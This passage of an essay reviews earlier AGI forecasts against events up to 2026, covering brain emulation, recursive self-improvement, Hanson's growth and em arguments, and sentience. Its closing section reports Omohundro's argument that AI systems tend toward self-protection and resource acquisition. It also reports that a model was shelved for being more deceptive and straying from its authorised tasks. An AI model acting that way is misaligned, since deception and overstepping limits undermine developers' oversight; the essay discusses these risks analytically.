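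In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual fly body. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called the result "a real uploaded animal" and reported 91% accuracy in its behaviour, but acknowledged that it could not form long-term memories. He thanked Robin Hanson as one of the company's advisers.

Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more cautious account. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain model, and reads the output of a few neurons that carry commands to the body. Those commands make the fly turn, speed up, groom or feed. Separate controllers, which learned to walk by imitating real flies, move the legs. The team chose by hand how strongly a given neuron affects a movement. What the fly sees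 has little influence on what it does.

So lifelike movement is weak evidence that the brain model is right. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) and three co-authors ran a deliberately absurd experiment in which they connected a worm's wiring diagram to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The creature walked like a real fly. Worms have no legs, so its ability to walk came from the training rather than the wiring.

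The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault made a similar complaint after the male map set off a wave of online videos in which a fly's brain appeared to play video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". He found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber video's creator admitted that the fly had learned one track and could not play others.

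Better maps should remove some of these shortcuts. The male fly map includes the nerve cord, which carries commands to the body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes another map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, that traces how the nervous system interacts with the rest of the body. But no simulated fly can learn yet, and a copied person who could not form memories would fall well short of what Koene had in mind.

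Koene's earliest date of 2031 now looks very unlikely. Current projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, only 2 to 3% of the whole. His later date of 2051 is still possible. He said the timing would depend on effort, which has been small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

### The route Hanson left out

Taken literally, neither of Hanson's forecasts has failed. His thirty years run to about 2040, and nobody has written a human-level AI by hand. But he also predicted that emulation would arrive long before any AI that people had designed, and that now looks doubtful.

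The AI that advanced fits neither of his categories. It consists of large networks that learn their abilities from data, which is closer to the route Arel had described to Olson the year before. By late 2026 such networks could do many expert tasks that take a person a day or more, though their performance was uneven. The most advanced brain models still could not reproduce everything a worm does. For emulation to come first, the networks that learn from data would have to stall below human level for years while brain mapping became far cheaper.

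Hanson was nevertheless right that engineers can produce intelligent behaviour without first understanding intelligence. They did so by training neural networks whose inner workings they still cannot fully explain, rather than by copying a brain as he expected.

Brain mapping now depends on AI, which is so far the reverse of Markram's expectation that brain models would replace AI. Google's programs trace the neurons in the fly maps, and Januszewski and Jain report that adding synthetic neurons to the training data made their latest system faster and more accurate. If emulation arrives by 2040, AI will probably have done much of the work needed to build it.

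Markram has not given up the idea. He told The Innovator that today's AI captures knowledge without understanding it, and that his company INAIT has worked out how the brain learns cause and effect. INAIT raised an initial $65 million, and its first product, which makes forecasts for businesses, has been in testing at banks and energy companies since January 2026. Andregg has accepted that AI will arrive before brain emulation. He expects superintelligence whatever happens, and promotes emulation as a way for people to keep up with it.

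## What did the interviewees expect to follow human-level AI?

Goertzel expected superintelligence within a few years of the first human-level AI. Arel thought that a human-level machine might need only better hardware to become superintelligent, but he was unsure when that would happen. Hanson was more concerned with the economy, which he thought could start doubling within months.

### Better designs or faster chips

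Goertzel has long argued that an AI as capable as its designers could take over their work and improve its own design. The British mathematician I. J. Good published the basic argument in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine than they could, and that machine could design a better one still. Kurzweil described a similar process to Olson in 2006, in which machine intelligence repeatedly examines and improves its own source code.

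The pace depends on whether each redesign is quicker than the last. Suppose the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before:

1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 years

Any number of redesigns would then fit into two years. But if each redesign takes 10% longer than the last, because engineers find the easy improvements first, ten would take about sixteen years. So a gap of only a few years is plausible if the AI's ability grows faster than the difficulty of improving it.

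Faster hardware would let the same program think faster. Kurzweil told Olson that the connections between neurons perform about 200 calculations a second, roughly a million times slower than electronics. A mind running a million times as fast as a person's would do a year of thinking in about 32 seconds. But a mind built from fast components could still be slow. Markram's simulated tissue ran on electronic chips and was still slower than real tissue, because each signal took so many calculations to simulate.

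Speed may not be enough for superintelligence either. A very fast mind of ordinary ability could do the work of a large staff, but it might not have any ideas that the staff couldn't. Arel had good reason to be unsure, because clusters much larger than the one he thought a rudimentary AGI would need already existed, and it was unclear how much the extra computing power would achieve.

AI has begun to speed up AI research, as Goertzel's argument requires. METR's 2026 estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, is the best evidence so far. A much larger speedup is harder to reach. If AI does a share p of the research work s times as fast as people, and the rest takes as long as ever, the whole goes faster by a factor of:

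1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

If AI takes over half of the work, the pace only doubles, even if the AI works instantly. A tenfold speedup requires AI to take over at least 90% of the work. Some of the rest is time spent waiting for experiments to run on scarce computers, which a smarter researcher can reduce but not eliminate.

### Hanson's argument from growth

In *Roberts On Robots*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes a singularity as a sudden, drastic social change that includes a much faster growth rate. Economists can measure a singularity defined this way, unlike one defined as a horizon past which nobody can see.

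His argument starts from the history of economic growth, which has been steady for long periods apart from jumps when people took up farming and when they industrialised. *Economics of the Singularity*, his 2008 essay for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, put the economy's doubling time at about 250,000 years for hunter-gatherers, 900 years for farmers and 15 years for industrial society. A third jump of similar proportions would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

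Hanson then considered which technology could cause such a jump. He ruled out energy and manufacturing because they make up too little of the economy, with energy accounting for under 10% of spending and manufacturing for about 15%. If a sector with a share s of the economy became free, and its workers and equipment moved to other uses, total output could rise once by a factor of roughly 1 ÷ (1 − s). Free energy would add about 11% and free manufacturing about 18%. An economy that doubles every twenty years already grows by that much in three to five years.

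Hanson's estimate that even complete success in nanotechnology would add less than a fifth to output is a serious objection to the hopes of other interviewees. Kurzweil told Olson that nanotechnology would produce almost any physical product at very low cost. Jim Von Ehr, the founder of the nanotechnology company Zyvex, expected to make simple, blocklike objects within five years and rapidly more complex ones after that. In an interview excerpted in Foresight Institute's *Zyvex founder Jim Von Ehr*, he compared this with the short time the chip industry took to grow from its first integrated circuit. The shares Hanson used could understate the effect, though, because a cheap new material or power source can let people build products that were impossible before.

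Labour is a much larger share, since most spending ends up paying for someone's work. It also limits what investment can do. In a standard textbook model, output is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, A is the level of technology, and α is about one third. Doubling capital alone raises output by only about 26%, because the same number of people have to operate twice as many machines. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output.

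People take some twenty years to raise and educate. Factories could turn out computers running brain-based AI as quickly as they make other equipment, so labour could double along with capital. Hanson concluded that the world economy could then double within months. The difference from ordinary growth soon becomes enormous:

| Time elapsed | Output if it doubles every twenty years | Output if it doubles every six months |
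|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.04 times | 4 times |
| 5 years | 1.19 times | 1,024 times |
| 10 years | 1.41 times | About 1 million times |
| 20 years | 2 times | About 1 trillion times |

The fast economy grows as much in five years as the slow one does in two centuries. It could hardly keep this up for twenty years, because it would run short of energy and materials.

The historical part of the argument is the weakest. Two jumps are very few to extrapolate from, and estimates of ancient populations are rough. In a 1993 study of population since one million BC, the economist Michael Kremer instead found a long acceleration, in which larger populations had more ideas and so grew faster. On his account, there is no series of sudden jumps for AI to continue. The point about labour is stronger because it does not depend on Stone Age growth.

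### Copies of a few valued minds

Hanson also expected copies of a few highly valued minds to make up most of our descendants. Scanning the first brain would be expensive, but each further copy would cost only the computer to run it. An employer who needed a thousand accountants could run a thousand copies of the best accountant anyone had scanned. Someone slightly worse at the job might have no copies.

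Hanson developed the idea in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of emulated people. He expected most of them to be copies of a thousand or fewer humans, and competition among the copies to push wages down towards the cost of running them. Total output could therefore grow extremely fast while the typical worker stayed poor.

Much of this forecast follows from inexpensive copying, whether of people or of AI models. AI companies in 2026 already run as many copies of a few models as customers will pay for. But none of those models is a copy of a person, and governments could limit copying people long before it became common. The forecast also assumes that employers would want so many identical workers, although a thousand copies of one accountant would tend to miss the same errors.

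Hanson discussed these ideas with the economist and podcast host Russ Roberts, who said they might sound crazy but that Hanson made them seem plausible. Hanson responded to Roberts's doubts by saying that brains are made of the same familiar parts as everything else, and that scientists know well how those parts interact locally. This is true of the physics but less true of the cells, as the failure to reproduce all the behaviour of a 300-neuron worm shows.

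### Would a simulated brain be sentient?

Markram's answer varied. In Jonah Lehrer's *Out of the Blue*, a 2008 *Seed* magazine article, he said that a brain built correctly would do everything. When Lehrer asked whether that included self-consciousness, Markram replied, "When I say everything, I mean everything." The answer on the Blue Brain Project's website was more cautious. Consciousness might emerge, it said, if it results from a critical mass of interactions, but nobody understood what consciousness was well enough to say.

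The cautious answer is easier to defend. If feeling depends only on what the brain's cells do, an accurate enough model of the brain would feel. But if it depends on something physical that a computer only calculates, such as the brain's electric fields, the model could behave exactly like a person and feel nothing.

Nobody has been able to test this, because no simulation of a whole human brain exists. A successful simulation would still provide some evidence that a chatbot can't provide. A language model can describe pain convincingly because it has learned from millions of human descriptions. A simulated brain built only from measurements of cells would have no such text to imitate, so if it began to puzzle over its own experiences, that would be harder to dismiss.

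Hanson's growth forecast does not depend on whether the copies are sentient, since an employer pays for the work either way. But if the copies are sentient, a world full of poorly paid ones matters a great deal morally.

### Effects by the end of 2026

The economy of 2026 shows no sign of the growth Hanson described. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. The larger figure is roughly what the US economy adds in four months of ordinary growth. The gain comes from spending on AI rather than from work AI does. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

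These figures do not refute Hanson, because his forecast was about brain-based AI that could replace workers in general. The share calculation he used to argue against energy shows why this condition matters. If AI did half of all work at no cost, output would double only once, and at 90% it would rise tenfold. Labour stops limiting growth only when AI can do nearly everything, including building more computers and power stations. In late 2026, AI agents still failed more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and much of the world's work is physical.

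The figures do show that AI can improve very quickly without much effect on output. The length of the tasks models can complete has been doubling every few months, but firms have to reorganise their work before they benefit, and people still have to do whatever the models cannot.

Most of the forecasts about what follows human-level AI cannot yet be judged right or wrong. Kurzweil gave Olson several unconditional forecasts with nearer dates, and some of those have failed.

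| Forecast | Condition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goertzel: superintelligence within a few years | Human-level AI exists | Condition not met |
| Arel: better hardware might be enough for superintelligence | Human-level AI exists | Condition not met, and he was unsure of the timing |
| Hanson: the economy doubles within months | Brain-based AI can replace workers | Condition not met |
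| Hanson: copies of a few minds form most of our descendants | Brain emulation works | Condition not met |
| Kurzweil: computers put images directly onto our retinas by 2015 | None | Failed as a forecast of everyday life |
| Kurzweil: virtual assistants can discuss subjects with us by 2015 | None | Failed on the date, but came true in the 2020s |
| Kurzweil: renewable sources meet all energy needs within twenty years, by 2026 | None | Failed |

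Conversation and more general ability arrived much closer together than Kurzweil had expected. He had expected AI assistants to help with routine transactions well before human-level AI. The assistants of 2015 could set a timer or look up a fact, but they could not sustain a discussion. ChatGPT made such conversations common from late 2022, and the same kind of system could soon write programs and pass professional exams.

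### Danger and control

In his NextBigFuture interviews about AI, Olson raised the problem of control only with Omohundro, when he asked about a sealed test environment. Omohundro had already written about the risk in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where he argued that systems pursuing almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took care to prevent it.

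The printed interviews with Goertzel, Arel, Markram, Hanson and Koene contain no question about whether human-level AI could be dangerous or how people would control it. Olson did not ask Kurzweil about this in 2006 either, though Kurzweil volunteered that the rise of machine intelligence "isn't an alien invasion", because he expected people to merge with it. The missing questions don't show what Olson thought about the danger, particularly since editing appears to have removed some of his questions.

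Two other interviewees have given their views elsewhere. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson said it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, because people would understand the problem better later and money spent now would not be available then. Goertzel is generally optimistic. According to Shapira, in *Dr Ben Goertzel vs Liron Shapira*, he thinks AGI is more likely to benefit humanity if many people develop it openly than if a few companies, governments or armed forces control it. He rejects the far more pessimistic view of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, although the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, sponsored some of Goertzel's early work.

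Hanson was right that researchers would later have more to study. They can now test actual systems for deception and disobedience, which nobody could do in 2010. But leaving safety work until a system is finished can delay its release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

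OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the interruption was short. But Goertzel and Arel, who made their forecasts depend on funding, had not allowed for this kind of delay, in which a developer has the money and a working system but decides that the system is not safe enough to release.
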